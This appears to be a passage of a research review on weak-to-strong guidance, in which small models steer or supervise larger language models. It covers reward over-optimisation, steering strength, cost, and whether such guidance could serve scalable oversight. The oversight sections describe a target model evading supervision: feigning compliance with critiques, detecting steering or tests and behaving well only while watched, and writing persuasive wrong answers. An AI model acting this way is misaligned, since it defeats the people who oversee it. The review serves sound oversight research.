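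The graders were again the Beaver models used to train the guide. In a check on one Mistral model, GPT-4 found a similar combined improvement, 17.6 points against 15.6. The method's settings were tuned on validation data separately for each target and benchmark. The results support intervening selectively with this guide. Because the targets had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, the results don't establish that a 4-million-parameter guide would work on a much larger model.

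### Over-optimising the guide's score

Searching more widely for a high score can eventually make answers worse because of the winner's curse. In an auction, the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. Similarly, the winning draft in best-of-N may be the best one or the one with the most inflated score. A larger N creates more chances for a draft to win because its score is too high.

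Suppose a score ranks answers well except in its top 5%, where high scores mostly reflect mistakes. The highest-scoring of N drafts then has a 1 − 0.95^N chance of coming from that group, which is 19% with four drafts, 56% with 16 and 96% with 64. Chunk-level search selects repeatedly within each answer, so it can reach that group with few drafts at a time.

More search with an imperfect score doesn't always lower true quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer. It still ranks answers correctly, so more search does no harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that under certain assumptions, the average true quality can change direction at most once as N grows. It may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall throughout, or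 fall and then rise.

Khalaf and colleagues tested this with 44-million-parameter scoring models that chose among N answers from a 1.4-billion-parameter model, and used a larger reward model as the gold reward. They drew 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, enough to study very large values of N. In some runs, the gold reward rose and then fell as N increased, while the small model's score kept rising. In others, the small model's score conflicted with the gold reward from the start, and the best policy was not to select at all.

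The same thing can happen with larger scoring models and checkable answers. Lin and Zhang used an 8-billion-parameter reward model to choose among answers from a target model of the same size on MMLU-Pro. As the number of candidate answers, N, rose from 2 to 48, accuracy peaked and then fell, although the chosen answers' scores kept rising.

A safety filter adds another source of error. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) considers systems that discard answers judged unsafe, then choose the highest-scoring one left. If 1% of generated answers are unsafe but pass the filter, a set of 64 has a 47% chance of containing at least one. If the score also favours these answers, the system will tend to choose them.

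Khalaf and colleagues tested a remedy called hedging. The program chooses a draft at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with the score, instead of always taking the top one. A temperature setting controls how strongly it favours high scores. Their algorithm finds the best temperature, or the best N, but it needs a sample of answers that a more trusted judge has also scored. In an artificial test where the score was wrong only for the top 5% of answers, hedging raised the true reward by about 10% over best-of-N once there were around 50 drafts. It also worked on the trained scoring models.

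Lin and Zhang's remedy is to generate better drafts and compare fewer of them, only a handful for each passage. Where the target model is uncertain, their program inserts the word it calculates would most increase the reward model's score, then lets the target continue. Accuracy kept rising as they allowed more computation, and in the main test it reached 54.0% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 52.5% for best-of-64.

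### Scoring text unlike the training data

A guide may score text inaccurately when it differs from the text the guide was trained on. Razin and colleagues' paraphrasing experiment showed that implicit rewards can fail when only the wording changes. Unfinished answers can cause the same problem. Most reward models are trained on complete answers, so a half-written explanation may get a low score even when it is going well.

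*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* measured the effect by steering every token with different kinds of score. A separate reward model graded the finished answers to 100 AlpacaEval prompts, with higher grades for better answers.

| Source of the score | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.81 | −17.96 |
| Reward model applied to unfinished text | −9.57 | −18.05 |
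| Reward model applied after looking several tokens ahead | −2.94 | −18.72 |
| Value model, every fragment trained towards the final reward | 3.13 | −12.43 |
| Value model, average over fragments trained towards the final reward | 5.53 | −8.52 |

Applying an ordinary reward model to unfinished text made Qwen's answers much worse. Looking ahead at a single continuation reduced the damage for Qwen but not for Llama, perhaps because one continuation doesn't reliably predict how the answer will end.

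Value models trained on fragments improved both targets. The simpler method trains the model to give every fragment the answer's final reward, and the resulting scores tended to be almost uniform. The better method requires only that the average score across fragments match the final reward, so the model can score some fragments higher than others. It learned to give lower scores to passages where the quality dropped. These value models were as large as their targets, so the table tests the training fix but doesn't show how well a small guide would do.

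The harm also depended on the task. On prompts testing harmlessness, the ordinary reward model improved both targets even when it scored unfinished text, though less than the value models did. The first few words of an answer often reveal whether it is a refusal, but the quality of a long explanation may not be clear until much later.

### Passing errors and values upward

Steering can pass on errors that the small model learned in fine-tuning. *ProxyThinker* (2025) found an example in models that answer questions about images. It used proxy-tuning at half strength to steer a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL model with a pair of 2-billion-parameter models.

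On questions about where objects are relative to each other, the large model scored 80.0% alone. The small model scored 70.8% after supervised fine-tuning, and steering with it lowered the large model's score to 73.4%. Fine-tuning the large model directly on the same kind of data gave 78.0%, so most of the loss came from using the small model. Steering with a small model trained by reinforcement learning lowered the score only to 77.2%, and it raised accuracy over the whole benchmark from 62.7% to 66.3%. The model trained by supervised fine-tuning did more harm despite scoring higher on its own, so how a small model is trained can matter as much as how well it performs.

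Guides pass on values as well as errors. When Zhang and colleagues trained MARA's guide only to be helpful, Mistral v0.1 gained 29.7 points in helpfulness on one dataset and lost 26.1 in harmlessness. With a guide trained only to avoid harm, it lost 55.8 points in helpfulness and gained 63.8 in harmlessness. Even their preferred mixture of the two objectives lowered helpfulness by 16.6 points. The same arithmetic can also weaken a target's safety training, because it transmits whatever the guide has learned.

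### Too much strength

Multiplying the log-probability difference by a larger number gives the small pair more influence over the target. In the invented example where fine-tuning pushed the small model towards "Boston" as Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace, full-strength steering changed the target's preference from "Paris" to "Boston". At half strength, the target would still have preferred "Paris". The preference switches at a strength of about 0.8.

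*ProxyThinker* steered a 32-billion-parameter target model with pairs of 7-billion-parameter models at strengths from 0.1 to 1.5. Strengths up to 1.0 generally improved on the unsteered target, but towards 1.5, performance approached that of the small tuned model alone. On MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, one of the small models scored 32.3% and the unsteered target 38.4%, so strong steering lost the target's existing advantage. The pair containing that small model raised the target to 40.3% at its best strength.

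With unlimited strength, the formula would select the token whose probability fine-tuning had increased by the largest factor. Both the target model and the small tuned model could still give that token a low probability, so very strong guidance could do worse than the small tuned model alone. The paper treats the small model's score as the limit at infinite strength, but the formula doesn't exactly imply this.

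Developers can avoid much of this damage by testing several strengths on a validation set. Two other tested remedies are setting the strength separately for each token, as Fan and colleagues do, and steering only uncertain tokens.

### Time and memory

Published running times often depend on the software as much as the method. *ProxyThinker* took 19,133 seconds to answer a set of MathVision questions with the standard software used in earlier studies, which left processors idle while they waited for each other. Splitting the large model across several processors and running the small models at the same time cut this to 501 seconds. A directly trained model of the same size as the large one took 451 seconds and was about equally accurate. *ProxyThinker* was therefore only 11% slower, but it needed eight processors and carefully designed software.

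Memory is harder to save because all three models must be loaded. At two bytes per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter target needs 64 gigabytes for its weights, and two 7-billion-parameter models add 28. The same pair adds only 19% to the weights of a 72-billion-parameter target. Best-of-N needs extra memory for a different reason, which is that generating many drafts at once means storing intermediate computations for each one. Lin and Zhang found that it needed more memory than their method.

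Making the guide smaller or calling it less often saves little time once the target accounts for most of the running time. MARA generated 31.4 tokens a second, compared with 20.6 for a 7-billion-parameter Aligner, which has to rewrite the whole answer. TUSA then reduced the number of candidate tokens the guide had to judge by 70%, but ran at about the same speed as MARA because the target's own computations took 94% of the time.

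Savings are larger when a method reduces the target's work. Combining sparse steering with best-of-N gave the same quality with three to six times fewer passes through the language model, because the drafts were better and fewer were needed. Savings also depend on answer length. On short dialogue answers, Lin and Zhang's method took 252 minutes for 100 prompts, while best-of-64 took 201. On the much longer MMLU-Pro answers, their method took 367 minutes and was more than three times as fast as best-of-64.

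## Comparisons of weak guidance at decoding time with weak supervision in training

A guide has to run every time the target answers a question. Developers who can change the target's weights can instead train it once on the small model's signal and then run it without the guide.

### The 2023 experiments

The usual reference point for this kind of training is the work of Burns and colleagues, who used GPT-4-family models as both supervisors and students. The tasks were language classification, chess puzzles and predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The students usually outperformed their supervisors. Burns and colleagues explain this by saying that a strong model already has much of the relevant knowledge from pre-training, so even flawed labels can show it which task to perform.

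Plain fine-tuning still left the students well short of models trained on correct labels. On the language tasks, adding a term to the training loss that rewarded the student for confident predictions, even when they contradicted the label, improved the results. With this term, GPT-4 supervised by a GPT-2-level model performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Results were much worse for predicting people's preferences, the task closest to alignment, where plain fine-tuning usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

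### Point by point

| | Guidance at decoding time | Training on weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| What the weak model supplies | Probabilities, scores, words or comments for the answer in progress | Labels for a set of training examples |
| Strong model's weights | Unchanged | Changed |
| Weak model needed in use | For every answer | Never |
| How errors enter | Directly, one answer at a time | Through whatever pattern the student learns from all the labels |
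| Usual test of success | Beating the unguided target | Beating the weak model |

The fourth row matters most for reliability. If a weak model mislabels 20% of the training examples at random, the student can't predict which ones, so it may learn the correct pattern and become more accurate than its labels. If the mistakes all concern one kind of question, the student can learn them as easily as the correct labels, and they stay in its weights. A guide's mistakes don't average out, because each one affects the answer being written, but they stop when the guide is removed.

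The two tests of success can also give different results. If the weak model scores 60 and training on its labels lowers the strong model's score from 75 to 70, the strong model still outperforms the weak one but does worse than it did before training.

### Fitting the log-probability difference

Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, use the same signal as emulated fine-tuning, but in training. For each answer y in a dataset, they reduce the squared difference between the two sides of

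γ × [log p_trained(y) − log p_target(y)] = log p_tuned(y) − log p_untuned(y)

When γ is 1, the strong model should change its log-probability for an answer by as much as fine-tuning changed the small model's. The main experiments use a γ of 0.1, so the change should be ten times as large.

The exact solution also subtracts the normalising term, log Z. Zhu and colleagues leave it out, arguing that Z will be close to one as long as the trained model remains a valid probability distribution. But Z depends only on the target's original version and the two small models, so training can't change it. If Z is far from one, the strong model may satisfy the equation for the answers in the dataset but can't do so for every possible answer.

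The method raised the win rates of two larger models on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests. DPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model's win rate from 2.4% to 4.0%. Training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on that small change raised its win rate from 39.7% to 49.6%, while applying DPO to it directly left it at 39.3%. In a Llama pair, DPO lowered the small model's win rate from 12.6% to 11.2%, but the 8-billion-parameter target still rose from 48.3% to 57.2%. The Tulu pair in weak-to-strong search showed the same mismatch between how much a guide improves and how much it helps the larger model.

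Some of the advantage over DPO comes from the tenfold strength, set by lowering γ from 1 to 0.1. Zhu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the difference between its own versions before and after DPO. It scored 10.9% with γ at 1, about the same as DPO's 11.2%, and 15.3% with γ at 0.1. The same model scored 27.7% when trained with the 1.5-billion-parameter pair, so strength can't explain all of the advantage, and Zhu and colleagues don't offer another explanation.

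In *ProxyThinker*, performance fell during generation as the strength approached 1.5. A strength of ten may still work in training because the strong model only has to approximate the target change, averaged over whole answers, and can stop well short of it.

What the model learns also depends less on the training text than it does in ordinary fine-tuning. When Zhu and colleagues used only the rejected answers from the preference data, the 7-billion-parameter model still gained 5.9 points, compared with 10.8 for the preferred answers. However, the two small models had learned from UltraFeedback, which contains GPT-4 ratings, and the main judge was GPT-4o mini. A Qwen judge ranked the methods in the same order, but the concern that the judge and the training ratings may favor the same kinds of answers applies here as it does to search.

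### Scoring the target's own text

A fixed dataset may not resemble what the target model writes. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write its own answers and training it to match a teacher's probabilities at each token. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) and *Proxy OPD* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replace the teacher's probabilities with the difference in log-probabilities between a pair of small models. In both papers, the small models were trained with reinforcement learning, mostly on problems with checkable answers.

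At each position, training favours tokens with a high log-probability difference and charges a price λ for drifting from the original target. The best next-token distribution is

p_trained = p_target × [p_tuned / p_untuned]^(1/λ), rescaled

This is emulated fine-tuning at a strength of 1/λ. Training and decoding are therefore two ways to reach the same distribution. Training adjusts the weights, while decoding calculates the distribution at each token. Both also score each token only by its own difference and ignore what follows, so even a perfectly trained target model would have the error caused by normalising one token at a time.

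The table compares this training with ordinary imitation of the tuned small model. Fu and colleagues use Qwen3 8B as the target model, and Feng and colleagues use a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1.

| Test and guide | Target before | Tuned guide | Target after imitating guide | Target after training on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues: mathematics, 1.7B | 17.3 | 25.5 | 28.3 | 36.6 |
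| Mathematics, 4B | 17.3 | 46.5 | 43.6 | 47.5 |
| Mathematics, Skywork 7B | 17.3 | 45.2 | 44.1 | 52.5 |
| Programming, 1.7B | 24.1 | 29.0 | 35.8 | 39.2 |
| Instruction following, 1.7B | 30.6 | 46.3 | 47.7 | 45.1 |
| Feng and colleagues: AIME 2024, 1.5B | 56.7 | 51.3 | About 50 | 63.1 |

The last row is the clearest case of a weaker model improving a stronger one. The target was already better than the tuned guide, and imitating the guide lowered its score to roughly the guide's level. The difference between the guide's tuned and untuned versions leaves out most of the weaknesses the guide had before training, and applying that difference raised the target's score by more than six points. Feng and colleagues found the same with Qwen3 4B, which rose from 72.5% to 77.6% with this guide.

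The other rows are less impressive as weak-to-strong results, because the guides started well ahead of the target. An 8-billion-parameter target ended only one point above its 4-billion-parameter guide. On instruction following, the difference did slightly worse than imitation, and the target finished below its 1.7-billion-parameter guide. Proxy-tuning also sometimes left the target below its guide.

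### Does the small model learn what the large one would?

Fu and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning changes a small model in much the same way as a large one, an assumption on which the decoding methods depend. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model directly by reinforcement learning and measured how this changed its log-probability for each token in 2,048 answers. They compared these changes with those in the 1.7-billion-parameter pair.

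The median correlation was 0.64. It fell to 0.47 for the signal that imitation uses, which is the small tuned model's log-probabilities minus the large untuned model's. The rank correlations of the changes were 0.32 and 0.29, respectively. The small and large models therefore seem to agree mainly on the tokens that changed most, which fits the evidence that reinforcement learning mostly matters at a small number of tokens.

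Mathematics scores peaked at a guidance strength of roughly 0.9 (λ of about 1.08) with the 4-billion-parameter guide and roughly 0.6 (λ of about 1.57) with the smaller one. Matching the emulated fine-tuning distribution more closely did not always improve the answers, so developers still need test problems to choose the strength.

Position in the answer matters too. Feng and colleagues trained on only the first 2,000 or so tokens of each answer, though test answers could run to about 32,000. The trained model's predictions still shifted in the intended direction far beyond that point. Training on 6,000 tokens shifted them further but lowered accuracy from 48.8% to 45.6%. They suspect that the small pair's scores become unreliable late in an answer, where the text looks less and less like what the small models would write. Ordinary emulated fine-tuning still applies those late scores. A decoding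 method could stop steering after a set number of tokens, but it would then rely on the early part of the answer to guide the rest.

### Letting the small pair write the training data

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) uses the small pair to write whole answers by contrastive decoding, subtracting the untuned model's log-probabilities, scaled by about half, from the tuned model's at each token. The strong model learns from these answers by supervised fine-tuning and then by DPO, which treats each of them as better than an answer the strong model wrote itself.

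The researchers used 3-billion-parameter guides and averaged scores on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

| Training data for the strong model | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| Untuned guide's answers | 23.4 | 14.1 |
| The same, with a confidence term | 25.3 | 16.0 |
| Tuned guide's answers | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| Contrastive answers | 48.0 | 36.7 |
| Contrastive answers, then DPO | 52.7 | 41.6 |

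Training on the untuned guide's answers is the closest of these to the 2023 method, and it seriously damaged the strong models' performance. These models already followed instructions, so poor examples could harm them more than they could harm a base model learning a classification task. Changing how the small pair generated its answers improved scores by about 12 points for Qwen and 9 for Llama over the tuned guide's ordinary answers.

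The guides were weak mainly in size. After DPO training, they averaged about 38 and 31, higher than the strong models they would teach. An 8-billion-parameter reward model had ranked the answers used in that training, so part of the preference signal passed to the strong models came from a model as large as they were.

Because the strong model only reads finished text, the two models can come from different families. A Llama guide brought Qwen2.5 7B to 51.7, almost as high as the Qwen guide did. The researchers also tested weak-to-strong preference optimization, but they replaced its training answers with the small model's own, which they acknowledge reduces its performance. This version lowered the Qwen model's average to 25.6. The result seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues, but it is weak evidence about the original method.

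### Training on corrections and comments

Correctors can also supply training data. Ji and colleagues paired Aligner's corrected answers with the originals and used the pairs as preference data, treating the correction as the better answer. They repeated this over three rounds.

Training on the corrections carries the break-even problem into the target's weights. When the target was right 95% of the time, the hypothetical corrector broke more answers than it fixed. About 70% of the pairs in which correctness changed would therefore teach that target to prefer a wrong answer. Avoiding this requires filtering the corrections before training, or using the corrector only on a target with plenty of errors to fix.

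Jin and colleagues filter the weak model's comments in their on-policy critique distillation. A weak critic comments on the strong model's own answers, and the strong model revises each answer. They keep a comment only if the revised answer is correct and the comment passes a check for relevance and usefulness. The strong model with the comment in its prompt is then the teacher, and the same model without the comment learns to match the teacher's token probabilities.

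This comes closest to a direct comparison between the two uses of a weak model. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, Phi-4 with 14 billion parameters scored 61.6% alone and 72.1% when a 3.8-billion-parameter critic commented on each answer. After training with a critic, it scored 68.7% without one, keeping about two thirds of the gain. But the critic used in training had extra fine-tuning. The first two scores also count one attempt per question, while the trained model's score averages eight. Finally, 68.7% was the best result among the checkpoints tested on the same questions.

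On science questions, a smaller pair of Qwen3 models gave a weaker result. Accuracy rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six rounds of training, then fell to 39.3%. The test had only 121 questions, so much of that gain could be due to chance.

The filter also limits what the experiment can show, because checking whether a revised answer is correct requires an answer key or a program that can verify the result. A developer who has one could train the strong model on its own correct answers without a critic, and Jin and colleagues don't report that control. A comment can also pass the first check when the original answer was already right, so only the second check can show whether the comment contributed anything.

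### Differences of cost and of principle

In practice, the two approaches differ mostly in when they use computation, since training uses it once and steering adds some every time the target model runs. Feng and colleagues' transfer took about four hours on eight A100 processors, or 32 processor-hours. If steering adds 11% to the running time, as in *ProxyThinker*'s best implementation, training uses less computation overall once the target has run for about 290 processor-hours. This is a rough estimate because the figures come from different models, but a busy commercial service would pass that point quickly. Training the small model takes the same computation either way.

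Training the small model can still take a long time. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning on 32 processors took 160 hours for the small model and 320 hours for the large one, so training the small model instead halved the time even for a single target. Fu and colleagues found that adapting the 8-billion-parameter model took about 15% as long as training it directly, but after including the guide's long training run, they project a total saving of only 15% across four targets.

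Decoding-time guidance and weak supervision in training differ in principle in their access to the large model's weights and in the information they can use. At decoding time, a critic can respond to the particular answer the large model gives, and a guide on a user's device can draw on personal details that the large model never had. Training can pass on only the information the small model had at the time. However, developers can check the training signal against known answers and discard the bad parts, which is impossible at decoding time for a new question whose answer nobody knows.

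Guides are also easier to keep separate at decoding time than in training. Fu and colleagues trained one target on three guides, for mathematics, programming and instruction following. Compared with separate training, the mathematics and programming scores rose slightly, but the instruction-following score fell from 45.1 to 38.8. With guidance at decoding time, a program could use only the guide that suits the request.

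It is still unclear whether the same pair of small models helps a large model more during training or during decoding. Zhu and colleagues discuss emulated fine-tuning and weak-to-strong search as related work, but compare their method only with other training methods. A fair test could use Fu and colleagues' models. One copy of the 8-billion-parameter target would generate answers with the 1.7-billion-parameter pair steering every token at the best strength, and another would answer alone after being trained with that pair. If the trained copy did better, it would have learned something more useful than the formula it was trained to approximate.

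## Whether the evidence bears on overseeing superhuman AI

People can supervise an AI system only where they can tell good work from bad. Systems far more capable than people may produce plans, proofs or programs that nobody can check directly. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways for a weaker supervisor to reliably supervise a stronger system, and several papers on small guides present their results as progress on this problem. Their argument is that if a 7-billion-parameter model can improve a 70-billion-parameter one, then people, or weaker models that people trust, might be able to steer systems more capable than themselves.

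The papers differ in how closely they tie their methods to overseeing superhuman AI. Zhou and colleagues call weak-to-strong search an instance of weak-to-strong generalization, but add that researchers still need to look for its failure modes. Ding and colleagues present their tree search as a response to the prospect that models will outgrow human feedback. Ji and colleagues offer Aligner as a contribution to "superalignment", OpenAI's name for the problem of keeping systems that surpass people aligned with human goals. Jin and colleagues design their whole method around such oversight, arguing that a critic can be useful even if it can neither solve the task nor judge the answer.

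### Why weak guidance might be enough

A supervisor needs to know much less to point a model in the right direction than to supply or grade the answer. In Jin and colleagues' competition mathematics test, comments from a much weaker critic raised the target model's accuracy from 71.7% to 75%. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* similarly argues that the scores from its small value models contained enough information about direction to steer larger models.

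The target also keeps its own knowledge, because nobody trains it on the weak model's mistakes. Since the guide is small and separate, developers can study, test and replace it without changing the target. For example, Ji and colleagues found signs that activity in the corrector's early layers determines how heavily it will revise an answer, while later layers carry out the revision.

The evidence that direction is enough is weaker than it looks. The rise from 71.7% to 75% is two more problems out of 60. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, comments raised first-attempt accuracy only from 50.5% to 52.0%.

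The gain was much larger on the instruction-following test IFEval, but the content of the comments seems to have mattered little. In one comparison, the target made 16 attempts at each prompt and succeeded if any final answer was right. It succeeded on 77.8% of prompts without comments and 90.8% when the critic commented on each answer. Jin and colleagues then reused a single comment for all 16 attempts, choosing where possible one that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, and the target still succeeded on 88.0%. Most of the gain may therefore have come from the chance to revise, but the comparison didn't include revision without a comment. Content mattered more on GPQA, where the target succeeded on 83.8% of questions without comments, 83.3% with the reused comment and 90.4% with a fresh comment on each answer.

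### The case for a more modest reading

These methods may mainly be a substitute for fine-tuning that takes less compute, which is useful even if the small model adds nothing that the developer couldn't have trained into the large model directly.

The papers' claims about reducing training support this reading. Zhou and colleagues also describe their search as a way to avoid tuning the large model. Xie and colleagues conclude that one run of reinforcement learning on a small image model can guide a whole model family. Ji and colleagues calculate that aligning a 70-billion-parameter model takes 11.25 times the training resources of a 7-billion-parameter corrector if done with DPO, and 22.5 times if done with RLHF.

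The modest reading also explains why steering has worked best for style, format and refusals, and why it sometimes lowers accuracy when the target has more knowledge than the guide. In most of the experiments, the developers had good labels and could have trained the large model on them. Someone overseeing a superhuman system might have no such labels. The two readings have different implications in that situation, but few of the experiments created it.

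### Where the guide's judgement came from

The guides in the best-known experiments learned from sources stronger than themselves. The Zephyr guide in weak-to-strong search learned from GPT-4's ratings, and Aligner learned partly from GPT-4's corrections. Ding and colleagues write that the strong model can "steal" preferences from a weak model that is already aligned. This leaves open how to align the weak model for tasks that people can't judge.

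Zhou and colleagues' summarising experiment didn't use GPT-4, but its labels came from the gold reward itself. The program picked the preferred summary at random, with a probability that depended on the difference between the two summaries' rewards. The labels therefore contained errors, but these didn't favour any particular kind of bad summary. People judging work they don't understand are likely to make more systematic mistakes, such as preferring a confident tone.

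Ji and colleagues' most direct test of their superalignment claim has a similar weakness. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on answers that a 13-billion-parameter Aligner had corrected. On their measure of wins minus losses, the large model gained 61.6% in harmlessness and 8.2% in helpfulness. But the large model had received only basic instruction training, and Alpaca 7B, a much smaller model, had written the original answers. The result shows that a large, poorly aligned model can learn from better examples, but not that a model can correct work it can't follow.

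The gains in harmlessness may also be weak evidence about harder kinds of supervision. When Ji and colleagues used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter target model on corrections, harmlessness rose by 57.1% and helpfulness fell by 51.3%. They note that safety is easier to assess than helpfulness and that a model can often become safer by refusing. A weak supervisor can teach refusal without understanding much about what a good answer would contain.

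Defenders of the oversight reading can reply that people don't need to be more capable than a system to be right about what they want. On this view, GPT-4 stands in for the people whose preferences the system should follow, and the guide's purpose is to transfer those preferences to a larger model. This reply is strong for tone, tact and any result that people can see for themselves, but weak when a preference depends on a fact they can't check, such as whether a program contains a hidden flaw.

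### Whether a guide can judge work beyond its ability

Recent evidence suggests that stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers without an answer key, using about 4,400 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. When stronger models wrote the answers, the checkers caught a much smaller share of the wrong ones and accepted only slightly more of the right ones.

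An invented example shows how this can remove most of the benefit of checking. Suppose a target is right 60% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Then 77% of the accepted answers are right, so checking adds 17 percentage points to accuracy. Now suppose a stronger target is right 80% of the time, but its mistakes are so plausible that the same checker accepts 80% of them, along with 90% of its right answers. Then 82% of the accepted answers are right, so checking adds only two points.

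*Variation in Verification* found that GPT-4o, though the stronger model, was sometimes no more useful than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for checking strong models' answers. This isn't evidence in favor of small guides, because neither model helped much in those cases.

Combining many weak checkers may work better than relying on one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) reports that combining checkers' scores improved performance by up to 8.5% over the best single checker. With 8-billion-parameter models both writing and checking answers, the method came within 1.6% of what 70-billion-parameter models achieved by majority vote. But combining checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. If they all score the same bad argument highly, adding more won't expose it.

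The most worrying cases are those in which the strong model is confidently wrong and the weak one is unsure. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) proposes a way to measure these blind spots. Several steering methods would leave such mistakes in place. Nudging intervenes only when the target is uncertain, and Zhu and colleagues' rule tends to keep the target's choice of word when the guide is uncertain. Both rules still improve average results. A safer system could withhold the answer or consult a person when the guide is uncertain, but it would be less useful if the guide were uncertain most of the time, as Zhu and colleagues' guide was.

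### Answers that only look good to the guide

Khalaf and colleagues' hedging method limits over-optimisation of a guide's score, but it relies on a more trusted judge, which might not exist for a superhuman target. Developers could decide how strongly to select by testing on easier tasks that people can check, but the score might fail sooner on harder tasks.

A more capable target may also make selection harder. *Variation in Verification* suggests that stronger models more often write persuasive wrong answers, which best-of-N can then pick.

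The best reply is to select lightly, since best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely. If the target writes a dangerously misleading answer once in 10,000 attempts, best-of-4 will return one at most once in 2,500 uses, however bad the guide is. The same limit applies to good answers, so light selection can't help much if the target rarely produces one. The limit also offers little protection if the target often produces misleading answers, as a deceptive model might.

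### Whether the target cooperates

Critique depends on the target acting on the critic's comments, and selection depends on at least one of the target's drafts being acceptable. A target acting to evade supervision could appear to follow a comment while ignoring it, or write drafts that differ in style but share the same flaw. Shifting token probabilities relies less on the target's cooperation, but the guide would have to recognise a harmful plan from the next few words.

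The target might also detect the steering. With emulated fine-tuning or nudging, the text it is continuing contains words it would have given a low probability. A model that could recognise both tests and steering might behave well while developers chose the guide and differently afterwards.

Jin and colleagues cite a related failure from weak-to-strong training. In *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2025), strong models behaved as intended on subjects within the weak supervisor's knowledge but remained misaligned on subjects outside it. Good results in areas a supervisor can check may therefore provide little evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere.

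Experiments with human supervisors raise a similar concern. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people to answer difficult questions after talking to GPT-3.5. In 72 conversations, the person reached the right answer although the model's initial answer was wrong. In 40 of these, the person drew out contradictions, pieced together the answer from the model's replies, or both. The researchers warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that was good at deception or had consistent mistaken beliefs.

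One advantage of inference-time guidance is that it leaves the target's weights unchanged, so training never rewards the target for fooling the guide, whereas reinforcement learning against a weak reward model can reward the target for fooling that model. Developers can also change guides without telling the target. These precautions remove one way a model could learn to evade supervision, but they don't help if it acquired the ability or the motive earlier.

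### Whether a small model stands in for a person

A small model is limited mainly by what it knows and how well it reasons. People share these limits, but they also get tired, have little time, and tend to trust a system that is usually right and to favour information that supports what they already believe (confirmation bias). Human oversight may therefore be worse than experiments with small models suggest.

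In their second study, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 people to each answer 48 two-choice questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that the model was usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

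The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. The group with the extra list got 73% of the questions right, the other group 74%, and GPT-4 itself 75%. A separate group of ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer also scored 73%. That group is too small for a reliable comparison, but its two best members did better than all 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers.

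Results had been more encouraging in a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, where people working with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to be right. They suggest that participants succeeded partly by answering the questions they already knew and trusting the model on the rest, a strategy that works only while people know things the model doesn't.

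These studies used models from 2023 and mostly non-expert participants. Domain experts judged only about 40% of GPT-4's suggested points useful. Better assistance might have improved the results. In the first study, showing people arguments for both answers made them more accurate when the model was wrong but gave no significant advantage overall.

The bias affects some steering methods more than others. A critic or corrector reads the target's answer before responding, much as the participants did. In weak-to-strong search, the small pair scores every candidate by the same formula, without using the target's capability or its ranking of the candidates, which removes one source of deference. But people still train the guide and decide whether it works, and if they already know the strong model's answers, their labels may pass the bias on to the guide.

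### An experiment that could tell the readings apart

A decisive test would train the guide only on labels from a weak judge, such as a small model or a group of non-experts, with no help from a stronger model. Researchers would know the correct answers but use them only for grading at the end. They would include many questions that the weak judge predictably gets wrong, such as questions involving common misconceptions or flawed proofs written in a confident style.

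Two more guides would serve as controls, one trained on correct labels and the other on labels with as many errors as the weak judge's, but scattered at random. If the guide trained on random errors worked much better than the one trained on the weak judge's errors, systematic mistakes would be the problem, and results from experiments with random label errors would overstate how well guides work under a weak judge.

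Each guide would steer a series of increasingly capable targets. For comparison, the researchers would test each target under four other conditions: alone, revising its own answers without a guide, fine-tuned on the same weak labels, and fine-tuned on correct labels. The results should differ depending on which of the two readings is correct.

| Measurement | If weak guidance can work as oversight | If it is mainly cheap fine-tuning |
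|---|---|---|
| Guide trained on weak labels instead of correct ones | Much of the improvement remains | Most of the improvement disappears |
| Questions the weak judge gets wrong | The target keeps most of its right answers | The target picks up the judge's mistakes |
| More capable targets with the same guide | The improvement persists | The improvement shrinks and may become a loss |

Methods that succeed with a slightly stronger target may stop working as the gap widens. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models oversight as a contest and rates the players with Elo scores, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points lower can expect about one point from 11 games. With a 400-point gap in general ability, the overseer's estimated success rate was 51.7% in a debate game, 13.5% in the deception game Mafia, 10.0% when looking for hidden flaws in code and 9.4% in a war game. These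 estimates already assume the best number of intermediate overseers, and they fall further for stronger systems.

The questions should become harder as the targets improve. Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions in that debate research stayed equally difficult, so better judges may have succeeded because they knew the answers rather than because they evaluated arguments better.

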